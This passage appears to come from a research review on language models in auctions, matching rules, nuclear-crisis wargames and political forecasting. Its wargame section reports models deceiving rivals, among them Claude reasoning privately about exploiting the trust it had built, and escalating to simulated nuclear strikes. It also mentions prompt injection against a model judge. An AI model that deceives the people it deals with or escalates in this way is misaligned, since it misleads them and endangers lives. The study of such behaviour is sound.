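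But a new description of the same auction misled two of them. It restated the second-price rule by telling bidders that the other bids set a "price to win", which the winner would pay. Claude Sonnet 5 had bid exactly its value, but now missed it by $8.70 on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. In 145 plans, most of them written in response to this description, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, although the auction was second-price. GPT-4o had misapplied the same idea as a rule of thumb. A stronger model can make the same mistake with correct mathematics, which may make the error harder for a client to spot.

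### Matching without prices

Schools and hospitals usually can't sell places to the highest bidder, so many use matching rules that turn people's rankings into assignments. In deferred acceptance, each student applies to her first choice. Each school holds the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choices. A school drops a student it is holding if someone with higher priority applies, and no place is final until the rejections stop. Suppose Ann prefers school X to school Y, and each has one place. X rejects her in favour of Ben. She then applies to Y, which is holding Cal but gives Ann higher priority, so Y drops Cal and takes her, as it would have if she had applied there first.

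Under the Boston rule, which Boston's public schools once used, every acceptance is final. Because Ann listed X first, she would have lost the place at Y to Cal in the first round. She would have done better to claim that Y was her favourite.

In top trading cycles, each student points to her favourite remaining school, and each school points to the remaining student with the highest priority. This always creates at least one closed loop. For example, if Ann has top priority at Y but prefers X, and Ben has top priority at X but prefers Y, the loop runs from Ann to X to Ben to Y and back to Ann. Each student in a loop gets the school she points to, and the process repeats with the remaining students and schools. Honesty is safe because Y keeps pointing to Ann until she gets a school, so she loses nothing by trying for X first.

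*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on these rules and two others. Five agents applied for five places in a story about jobs, high schools or nurseries. Every agent knew everyone's true preferences, so a profitable lie was as easy to find as possible. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of rule, story, model and set of preferences.

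Under deferred acceptance, 95% of the models' rankings were honest, compared with about 55% of people's in an earlier experiment with the same two sets of preferences and the same explanation of the rule. A variant that cancels some priorities when they block other students without helping their holders can reward lying. Under this variant, the models were honest 87% of the time, compared with about 70% for people. Deferred acceptance guarantees that honesty is best, and the models were more honest under it than under the variant, but people were less honest.

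A high rate of honest reporting is weak evidence of understanding by itself, because the instructions give each agent its true ranking and a model could just copy it. But under the Boston rule, both models often misreported their preferences, and the agents that did so often got a place they preferred to the one they would have got if every agent had been honest. The models were therefore responding to the incentives rather than just copying the ranking.

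But under the variant of deferred acceptance, the models' lies often left them worse off. Under top trading cycles, where a lie can never help, Gemini 2.5 Flash was typically honest only 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 misreported more often in the job story than in the school and nursery stories, although the rules and preferences were the same. Hoshino and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had misunderstood the more complicated rules or had tried too hard to game them.

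Memory may also have helped. Some agents named the rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither. A model that recognises deferred acceptance can recall that honesty is best without working it out. Recall is good enough in practice if the description is familiar, but Claude Sonnet 5's failure in the reworded auction shows the risk of relying on it when the wording changes.

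Even with these errors, the rules worked better than free negotiation. Hoshino and colleagues called a result stable if no two parties, such as an applicant and an employer, would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Deferred acceptance produced stable results in at least 86% of trials under every condition. When the same models negotiated in randomly assigned pairs, they reached stable results in at most 60% of trials. When applicants could choose whom to talk to, stable results were usually less common than under deferred acceptance, but their share came close to 100% in a few conditions.

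Breaking a rule into simpler questions may also help, but researchers have to measure the result carefully. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of deferred acceptance that asks students one at a time whether a particular school is their favourite among those left. In May 2026, they reported perfect honesty from all four models. By September, they had found that they had been scoring a student as honest if she had revealed too little to compare two schools. They then checked each answer and found 16 errors in 194 decisions by Claude 3.5 Haiku, 3 in 210 by Gemma, and none by the other two models.

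### Can models design the rules?

A designer has to get people to reveal what they want. In the earlier example of the two towns, the council split the cost of a clean-up in proportion to the benefit each town reported, so both had a reason to under-report. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, a family that includes the second-price auction, can solve this problem. Each town pays half the clean-up's cost of 3 if it goes ahead. A town whose report changes the decision also pays a charge equal to the loss this causes the other town.

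Each town would benefit by 2 and pay a fixed 1.5, so each gains 0.5 if the clean-up goes ahead. Town A can no longer reduce its bill by reporting 1. If it reports 0, the reported benefits no longer cover the cost and the council cancels the project. Town A then loses its gain of 0.5 and pays a charge of 0.5 for Town B's loss. Honesty is best for Town A whatever Town B reports. The charge has to go to an outsider, because Town B could otherwise gain by reporting falsely to increase it.

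Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, let a model act as the designer, but gave it a much easier task. Google's Gemma 3 12B could add statements to the players' instructions and change the number of message rounds in games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, but it could not change the payoffs. A statement such as "go to football tonight" can help in the Battle of the Sexes, because both players have a reason to go if each expects the other to follow it. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, defecting would give a player a higher payoff regardless of the statement.

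The researchers also gave the designer each player's private information, so no player could mislead it. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model could design rules that make honesty the better choice for players. The contracts that models wrote for Tewolde and colleagues did change the payoffs, but everyone already knew what the others stood to gain. A better test would give a model the council's problem without telling it the towns' benefits, then have a program search for lies that would leave a town better off under the model's rules.

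### Rules in ordinary language

Models can also apply rules people have written in ordinary language, where nobody can list every possible report in advance. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) considers a company that wants to move its computer systems and asks several providers for advice. A single language model could read their proposals, choose a provider, judge whether the work succeeded and decide the payment. A provider could then gain by writing a proposal that influences how the model later judges its work, for example by describing an easy milestone as proof of success.

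Della Penna's solution is to let advice influence the decision but not the judgement that determines the adviser's pay. That judgement should come from evidence the adviser doesn't control, such as hidden tests or the customer's acceptance of the work. Some influence may remain, and Della Penna proves that honest advice still pays best if

*γ* > *D* + 2*Lε*.

Here *γ* is how much more an honest adviser earns than a dishonest one when neither can influence the judge. *D* is the most an adviser could gain from swaying the decision itself. *L* is the difference between the highest and lowest payments the judge can award, and *ε* is the most an adviser's report can change the probability of any set of verdicts. The 2 appears because the judge's weakness can lower an honest adviser's payment and raise a dishonest adviser's, each by up to *Lε*.

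Paying advisers more can outweigh their interest in the decision, but only if they can't easily influence the judge. Suppose honesty earns an adviser 3 more, payments vary by 10, and a report can shift the verdict's probability by 0.1. The adviser's influence on the judge then offsets 2 of the 3, so honesty is sure to pay only if the adviser could gain less than 1 from swaying the decision. Doubling all the payments doubles *γ* and *L*, which raises this limit to 2. But if a report can shift the probability by 0.15, the adviser's influence offsets all 3, and larger payments don't help.

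This result is theoretical, and its practical value depends on how large *ε* is for real models. Della Penna cites evidence that language models favour text they recognise as their own, which would give an unearned advantage to an adviser who uses the same model as the judge. Prompt injection, which one agent used in the MIT bargaining competition, is a more direct way to influence a model. Della Penna's condition also doesn't address advisers who collude.

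### Compromises and dishonest parties

A model may write compromises that honest parties like but that still reward exaggeration. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, simulated groups writing a shared document, such as a community's constitution. Each member has an ideal text, and software represents the texts as points, with similar ones close together. A mediator picks two coalitions and proposes a text between their positions, closer to the larger coalition's. In the simplest version, members approve the proposal if it is closer to their ideal than the status quo is. The process ends when one coalition contains a majority, and the simulated groups settled on texts that a majority preferred to the status quo.

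Briman and colleagues assume that the mediator knows everyone's ideal text. If members had to report their ideals, some could gain by exaggerating. Suppose the document sets a budget that is currently 0, and one member wants 40 while another wants 60. The mediator proposes the average, 50. If the member who wants 60 claims to want 80, the proposal rises to 60. The other member still approves, because 60 is closer than 0 to the 40 they want.

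On a single scale like this one, choosing the middle request would solve the problem. If a third member wants 70, the middle request is 60. That member can't raise it by asking for 100, and the member who wants 40 can't lower it by asking for 0. But the texts of a constitution don't lie on a single scale, so the mediator can't just pick the middle one.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine (2024) mediates discussions between real people, and *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) describes it as intended for divisive political topics. Participants write down their opinions, and a language model drafts statements that the group might endorse. The system predicts how each participant would rank the drafts and uses a voting rule to choose one. Participants can then criticise the chosen draft, and the system revises it. Participants generally preferred its statements to those of human mediators.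 This is evidence that a model can find wording people like, but it doesn't show that the procedure would resist manipulation.

A participant could try to gain by misstating her views. Someone who would accept a small tax increase might write that she could accept none, hoping the system would predict that she'd rank every draft with an increase lower. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem suggests that no voting rule would remove this possibility in general. Her lie might also backfire, as the models' lies often did under the variant of deferred acceptance, because she wouldn't know how the drafts would change. People have little reason to take that risk over a statement with no practical effect, but they would have more if it decided a budget.

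A mediator can favour one side even when everyone is honest. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that models from several popular families introduced consistent biases when they drafted or improved texts on contested topics. A party that knew about such a bias could gain without misstating its views, by arguing for a particular model as mediator.

These studies therefore offer only theoretical or indirect evidence on whether AI-written compromises hold up when parties lie. Della Penna's condition describes what a procedure would need to resist lying, and Hoshino and colleagues found that models that know everyone's preferences can exploit a rule that rewards lies. A direct experiment would give each party a private ideal outcome, pay it according to how close the agreement came to that ideal, and let it tell the mediator anything. Researchers could then compare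 the agreements with those the mediator reached when it knew the true ideals, and measure how much each party gained by lying.

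## How do models reason about threats between states?

In the earlier example of the two towns, a regional council could fine a town that refused to pay for a clean-up. Nuclear-armed states have no such council above them, so they try to influence one another with threats. In simulated crises, recent models reason at length about credibility and reputation, and they often escalate. How far they escalate depends heavily on the rules, the scenario and the instructions. None of the crisis simulation studies described here tested a GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 model.

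### Credible threats

A threat is credible if carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest. Suppose a state warns that it will go to war if a rival seizes a border post. The state would lose 10 if it gave up the post, and each side would lose 100 in a war. The rival first decides whether to seize the post, and the state then decides whether to fight. A rival that knows these payoffs can predict that, once the post is taken, the state would accept losing 10 rather than fight and lose 100. The rival therefore ignores the threat and takes the post.

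Uncertainty can make the same threat work. The rival may suspect that the state's government would rather fight than lose the post, because the loss would bring the government down. If the rival values the post at 10 and war at −100, and the chance of war is *p*, its average payoff from seizing the post is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*. This is negative whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%, so the threat can deter the rival even if it thinks the state probably won't fight.

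Reputation can also make fighting worthwhile. Suppose the state has twelve such posts, and its neighbours will seize the other eleven if it gives up the first without a fight. Giving way would then lose the state 120, so a war that loses it 100 is the better choice if it deters the neighbours. But reputation depends on uncertainty. If everyone knew the payoffs for certain, nobody would expect a fight over the last post. Fighting over the eleventh could not protect the twelfth, and by backward induction, fighting over any earlier post could not protect the ones after it.

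Some recent models reason backward from a known end. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model play a simple conflict game against copies of themselves. In each period, both sides chose whether to attack, and any attack ended the game. The payoffs were ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, with attacking equivalent to defecting. When the agents didn't know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in war. Letting them exchange messages lowered this to 42.5%, although the messages weren't binding. When the agents knew the game would last ten periods, all 80 games ended in war, and the models' private reasoning included explicit backward induction. By contrast, GPT-4 took no account of the final round in the ten-round games that Akata and colleagues ran.

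### A simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a more elaborate test, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One state had more nuclear warheads (1,944 against 347), and the other had far more troops (140 divisions against 16). Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

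In each turn, a model assessed the situation and the rival's honesty, then predicted the rival's next move. It then wrote a public signal of what it intended to do and separately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the rival's cities. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the value, between −95 and 1,000, that Payne gave each action.

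The models' input included the rival's signals and actions from the last five turns. If a rival had taken nuclear action far beyond its signal, the record of this betrayal lasted longer and lost about 15% of its weight each turn. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating further, and only the side responsible learned that the escalation was accidental.

Payne reports that 95% of games reached tactical nuclear use (strikes on military targets) and 76% reached strategic threats (threats against major cities). The table shows how often each model reached these levels and its wins against the other two.

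| Model | Reached tactical use or higher | Reached strategic threats or higher | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

All-out nuclear attacks on cities happened three times. Gemini chose one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and the accident rule raised it to the maximum.

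Payne's 95% figure counts games with any action whose hidden value was at least 450, the value of a limited nuclear strike. Two of the actions above that level are threats, so the figure may include games in which neither side fired a nuclear weapon. It is also a share of games rather than decisions. One of Payne's tables lists only 28 actions at this level that left the rival a turn to respond, out of about 650 actions.

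GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios. It reached the level of tactical use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A deadline leaves no future in which restraint might be rewarded, as in the last month for the agents fishing a shared lake. But the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, including an imminent first strike and the overthrow of the government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

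### Evidence of strategic reasoning

Payne reports that the models deceived their rivals, inferred the rivals' intentions and reflected on their own weaknesses. This evidence of sophisticated reasoning has to be judged separately from his evidence about escalation, because a model can reason well about a rival and still choose restraint.

Claude is the main example of deception. When its actions were at a low level, they matched its signals 84% of the time. At middle levels, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. But grouping the results by level of action exaggerates the pattern, because higher actions have more room to exceed their signals. The rival also saw each signal only after both sides had acted, so a false signal could affect what it expected later but could not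 mislead it about that turn's move.

The models' private reasoning is better evidence. In *Shall we play a game?*, a summary of the study, Payne (2026) quotes a passage in which Claude reasons that its own earlier responses have led its rival to expect restraint, and that a sudden escalation will exploit this mistake. Here Claude infers what the rival believes and how to use it. Payne describes the deception as spontaneous, but the game required models to choose a signal and an action separately and to rate each other's honesty every turn. Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy harness similarly prompted models to consider whether to keep their promises.

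The evidence that the models predicted their rivals well is weaker than it first appears. Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the rival's action 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. But all the conventional actions have values between 3 and 100, so a forecaster who always predicted "limited military probing" (value 50) would have met this standard whenever the rival stayed below the nuclear level. Judging by Payne's counts, rivals did so in slightly more than half of their moves.

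Some of the worst errors came near deadlines. GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out, and in one game Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that these false alarms were hiding a real strike. But Gemini predicted only a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2's next move ended in all-out nuclear war. Like GPT-4 in Fan and colleagues' simple games, Gemini did not act on its own reasoning.

The accidents tested reasoning about private information. Accidents occurred in 46 turns, and no model ever told its rival that an escalation had been unintended. The rivals usually read the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the common human error of explaining others' behaviour by their character and overlooking the circumstances. But admitting to an accident might not have helped much, because a state that had attacked deliberately could make the same claim.

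### Evidence about escalation

Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Rivals de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%. After the other 73%, rivals escalated or stayed at the same level, but Payne doesn't report how often each followed a threat. The figures show that most threats failed to make rivals de-escalate, but not that threats caused escalation. To estimate the effect of threats, researchers would also need to know how often rivals de-escalated without being threatened.

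GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, and it often failed to carry them out. In the border-post example, the correct response to an empty threat is to ignore it. The low success rate may therefore mean that rivals judged credibility well, not that threats between models generally fail. Actions were no more effective, since rivals de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

Payne's other main finding is that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. When the models de-escalated, they reduced the violence without making any concessions. The mildest action they chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of choices.

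The rules gave the models good reasons not to make concessions. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had taken the more escalatory action, by an amount that depended on the gap between the two sides' actions. A side that got far enough ahead won outright. A state that made a concession while its rival attacked would therefore lose territory, and nothing in the rules rewarded it for avoiding a war. Nuclear strikes destroyed military forces, but the score didn't count deaths. Payne describes the contest for territory as zero-sum, whereas Schelling classed wars as mixed-motive games.

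The scenarios also included warnings against backing down. In one, allied nations had said they would reconsider their alliances if the model's state appeared weak. In another, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". A third described the nuclear taboo as existing for good reason but required the leader to consider every option because the nation's survival was at stake. A model that escalated in these scenarios may have been acting on the information it had.

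Differences between the models are harder to explain in this way, because they played under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached strategic threats and ended after 16 turns. Some pairings played only one game, so chance could explain part of these differences.

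### Model, scenario or instructions?

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found some form of escalation in all five models they tested, including nuclear strikes in rare cases. Newer models have since replaced those five. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models escalate because of the text they are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, but much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would use them.

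In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) offer a different explanation based on their own wargame. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They had AI players lead Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute, and ran three versions a few times each. In the first, the players set their own goals and avoided war, despite some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

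They therefore suggest that escalation may come from the game's objectives rather than the model's disposition, but stress that so few runs cannot settle the question. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since their players had no assigned goals at first and could write any move instead of choosing from a menu. They do not know which difference mattered, and they do not name the models they used.

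They propose three studies. The first would run one fixed version of a model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether players choose from a menu or write their own moves, and whether they set their own goals or receive them. If escalation appeared only with assigned goals, the instructions would be the likely cause. If it appeared in all four combinations, the model or the scenario would be the more likely cause.

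The second study would test when models recite history instead of reasoning. In Napoleonic wargames League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation in the game. In the study, they would start from an accurate historical scenario and change it step by step until the model departed from what happened. The third study would repeat the first two with other models.

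*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a game about the sovereignty of Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt encouraged coercion, and framing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation. Escalation in this game included economic pressure and hostile rhetoric, so the result doesn't show that prompts encouraging coercion would also lead models to use nuclear weapons.

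*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 76 escalation scenarios. Each model recommended one of five actions, including nuclear threats and nuclear use. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended one of these two, and nearly all of those were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Including nuclear use among the options is therefore not enough by itself to make models recommend it regularly.

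Small rates per decision can still add up over a long game. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it at least once. Part of the gap between Payne's 95% and the low rates that Jensen and colleagues found may therefore arise because Payne's figure is a share of games, while theirs are shares of decisions.

The models' advice also varied for reasons unrelated to the incentives. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models made the final decision in a crisis whose first nine rounds were fixed, and only the language of the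 prompt changed. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

The model, the scenario and the instructions therefore all seem to matter. Given the same prompts, 27 of the 28 pairs of models in the nuclear benchmark differed significantly in how they escalated, so the instructions alone cannot explain the differences. No experiment has yet varied all three together, so nobody knows which contributes most to results like Payne's.

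### Comparisons with people

A high rate of escalation is hard to interpret without knowing what people would do in the same game. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, March 2026) compares models with groups of students at US universities who had taken part in four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a government or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round, from menus of three to six options. Six models then chose from the same menus: Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus.

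In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% (Grok) to 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second, agreement fell to 16% to 33%, about what random guessing among three to six options would give (17% to 33%). Agreement was highest in the wildfire simulation, where the parties' interests conflicted least, and lowest in the Arctic simulation.

Solopova and colleagues attribute the drop to the growing complexity of the scenarios, but the set-up may explain it better. The students discussed the results of the first round before making their second choices. Under the published prompt, the model has to give its moves for both rounds in a single answer, so it apparently had to choose its second moves without seeing the results of the first. One model also decides for all the governments at once, so it has no rival whose intentions it needs to work out.

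Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models' increase was larger. The models' explanations mostly sounded cautious. The most common main argument, in 34% to 38% of explanations, concerned stability and de-escalation, and Solopova and colleagues conclude that the models argue cooperatively, with little adversarial reasoning. But their definition of this category also includes deterrence, signals to adversaries and the balance of power, so it could cover an argument for a show of force. The percentages are only for the models, so they don't show whether the students argued differently.

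An earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues used national-security experts instead of students. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China, and their responses changed with the scenario. That simulation had no nuclear options, so it can't serve as a human baseline for Payne's game.

### What a simulated crisis can show

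A model loses nothing by launching a simulated nuclear strike. Payne notes in his summary that the instructions reminded the models how devastating nuclear war would be, but that their reasoning showed little horror. They may have given little weight to the deaths or recognised that nobody would die. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* provides some evidence that the fictional setting matters. Several of the nine models it tested refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine made a choice when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Human players also know that a wargame is not real, but they can draw on their own fear of war.

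The design would still influence the outcome if players could write any move instead of choosing from a menu. Payne's fixed actions let a formula decide what happens next, although that formula favours force. With open-ended moves, someone has to judge the effects. When that judge is also a language model, its text determines what becomes true in the simulated world, as Matlin (2026) points out in *Position*, a paper on the use of such wargames. The judge could then escalate a crisis even if both players were trying to calm it down.

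Human data to compare models against will remain scarce for nuclear decisions, because no two states have fought a nuclear war. Panda and Reddie therefore argue that games played only by models can teach us about models, but not about how human leaders would behave. Matlin argues that no such game should inform military planning or policy without a documented safety case that others can audit. Matlin would use open-ended wargames to find failures in models that might influence decisions.

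For judging a model's advice in a real crisis, changes in its behaviour within one game are more informative than the overall rate of nuclear use. The 95% rate in Payne's study depends on his rules, and no comparable human figure exists. But if a model becomes much more aggressive when someone rewords or translates its instructions while the payoffs stay the same, its advice could be unreliable in the same way. Researchers could also give people Payne's scenarios, menu of options and scoring rules. If most people also refused to make concessions, the refusal would be better evidence about the game than about the models.

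## Can models read the incentives of real political leaders?

AI forecasting agents predicted the political events of late 2025 fairly well. Expert reviewers found serious reasoning errors in fewer than one in five of even the most accurate agent's worst forecasts. Some of those errors concerned leaders' motives, such as taking a public threat too literally or failing to consider why a government might want to act now. Newer models have also done well in forecasting tests, but nobody seems to have reviewed how well they infer leaders' motives.

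### Politics without a payoff table

Payne's crisis game gave each leader a fixed list of actions, but real politics has no such list. To predict whether a parliament will pass a stalled bill by December, a model has to work out who can block the bill, what they gain by delaying it, and what could change their minds. The decisive fact may be in a document that doesn't mention the bill. The people involved also use their statements to influence the outcome, as when a union leader announces a strike to pressure the employer as well as inform the public.

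Nobody can look up a politician's true incentives to check a model's answer, so researchers ask models for the probability of an event and compare it with the outcome. This test is indirect, because a forecaster can predict a vote correctly for the wrong reason, or understand everyone's motives and still be wrong by chance. Researchers therefore need to read the reasoning as well as score the forecast.

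### The Brier score

Researchers usually measure forecast accuracy with the Brier score. A forecast of probability *p* scores (*p* − 1)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Researchers average the scores over many questions, and lower is better. As *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out, forecasts of 55% and 95% make the same yes-or-no prediction but express very different confidence. The 55% forecast scores 0.20 if the event happens and 0.30 if it doesn't, while the 95% forecast scores 0.0025 or 0.90. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

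*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that the Brier score gives forecasters an incentive to state what they really believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the forecaster does best by reporting *p* = *q*. This makes the score incentive-compatible, like a second-price auction. Because of the last term, even someone who correctly gives an event a 70% chance expects to score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so a single bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting.

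### Forecasting the past

When researchers ask a model about past events, it may have seen the outcome in training or may find it online. Asking about future events means waiting for the answers, and the test can never be repeated under the same conditions. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems with a frozen archive. It used 1,417 questions from October 2025 whose answers were known by the end of that year, with an average of about 10,100 saved web pages per question. The researchers tested models whose training data ended before October 2025 and let them search only the archive. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, seemed to have information that nobody could have had in October.

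Each agent received a short prompt with no forecasting advice and could search and read for up to ten rounds. The last column of the table shows the models' results when they received ready-made research summaries instead of a search tool.

| Model | Brier score, own research | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score, same summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.153 |
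| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.163 |

The middle columns cover forecasts the agents made from their own research, and Grok answered only 1,300 of the questions that way. Calibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, so lower is better. Refinement measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't, so higher is better. Grok was the best calibrated but the least accurate. Liptay and colleagues compare Grok to a London weather forecaster who gives the usual chance of rain every day without looking at a radar.

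A forecaster who gave every question the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have had a Brier score of about 0.20. For every agent, the Brier score minus calibration plus refinement gives this baseline. Opus 4.6's Brier score was about a third lower than the baseline.

Opus 4.6 lost its lead when all four models worked from the same summaries. FutureSearch's *Opus 4.6 does better research, Gemini 3.1 has better judgment* concludes that Opus is better at finding information and Gemini is better at weighing it. An agent can misread a leader because it never finds the fact that reveals a motive, or because it finds the fact and gives it too little weight.

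Liptay and colleagues all work at FutureSearch, a forecasting company. They also built a forecaster that averages several runs, draws on forecasts of related questions and corrects for known biases, among other methods. It scored 0.119 on 1,367 questions that both it and Opus 4.6 completed, compared with 0.130 for Opus 4.6 (lower is better).

### The expert review

Experienced human forecasters then reviewed 130 of Opus 4.6's forecasts, roughly the worst 5% by Brier score and the worst 5% relative to the better forecaster. They looked for errors that an expert human would be unlikely to make, and the researchers kept only errors that the agent repeated in a second run. Even in this group, the reviewers judged most forecasts to be good and found significant errors in 24, or 18% of those reviewed and less than 2% of all the questions.

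Some errors were specific to forecasting. The agent sometimes considered the most extreme version of an outcome, showed that it was unlikely, and then gave milder versions too low a probability as well. It also relied on past patterns after circumstances had changed, or analysed a question well and then made a more cautious forecast than its analysis supported. In the other errors, the agent misjudged whether political and business leaders would do what they had said, or missed the main incentive they faced. Liptay and colleagues describe one case of each in detail.

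### The Nigerian lecturers' strike

One question was whether Nigeria's Academic Staff Union of Universities would start a new nationwide strike of at least seven days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The union had begun a two-week warning strike on 13 October, too early to count. Its president, Chris Piwuna, had told reporters that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". Opus 4.6 put the chance of a new strike at 72% in the first run and 75% in the second.

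The agent relied on this quotation and on the union's announced sequence of an ultimatum, a warning strike and an indefinite strike. But Piwuna had said at the same press conference that the union would meet after the warning strike to decide when to begin the next one. The agent noted this during its research but left it out of its final reasoning. It also knew that talks had made progress on five of the union's seven demands, but gave this little weight.

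A union benefits from making a believable threat whether or not it plans to strike, so the threat is weak evidence of its plans. Suppose half of the unions in this position intend to strike and all of those threaten to, while 90% of the unions that would rather settle make the same threat. The threat should then raise the estimated chance of a strike only from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.45), or about 53%. A step that a union hoping to settle would avoid, such as breaking off talks, would be much stronger evidence of an intent to strike.

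The better forecaster put the chance of a new strike at 30%. Its reasons were progress in the talks and the union's habit of giving the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike. A separate four-week ultimatum from the Nigeria Labour Congress let the union wait without losing face, and universities would soon close for Christmas. On 22 October the union suspended its strike and gave the government a month. In December the two sides signed an agreement that included a 40% pay rise. There was no new strike, so Opus 4.6 scored 0.72² = 0.52 and the better forecaster scored 0.3² = 0.09.

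The outcome alone doesn't prove that 72% was unreasonable, since events with a 72% chance fail to happen 28% of the time. The agent also had evidence for a strike. Many union branches had reportedly voted to continue, and the agent recalled that earlier warning strikes had usually led to longer ones. Its clearest mistake was to treat a decision the union had openly postponed as already made.

### The Brazilian recycling bill

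Another question was whether Brazil's Chamber of Deputies would approve a national policy on the circular economy (recycling and reuse) between 15 October and the end of 2025. The chamber had repeatedly put the bill on its agenda that year without voting on it. Opus 4.6 gave approval a 30% chance, citing these delays, unresolved procedural motions and industry complaints that the text had become a "legislative monster".

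But Brazil was about to host COP30, the United Nations climate summit, starting on 10 November. This gave the government a reason to want an environmental law passed quickly, and a group of environmentalist legislators had listed this bill as a priority for the summit. The agent made 17 searches, mostly about bill numbers and procedure, and none mentioned COP30 or climate. The better forecaster gave the bill a 70% chance and called the summit "an exceptionally strong political catalyst". The chamber approved the bill on 29 October, so Opus 4.6 scored 0.49 and the better forecaster 0.09.

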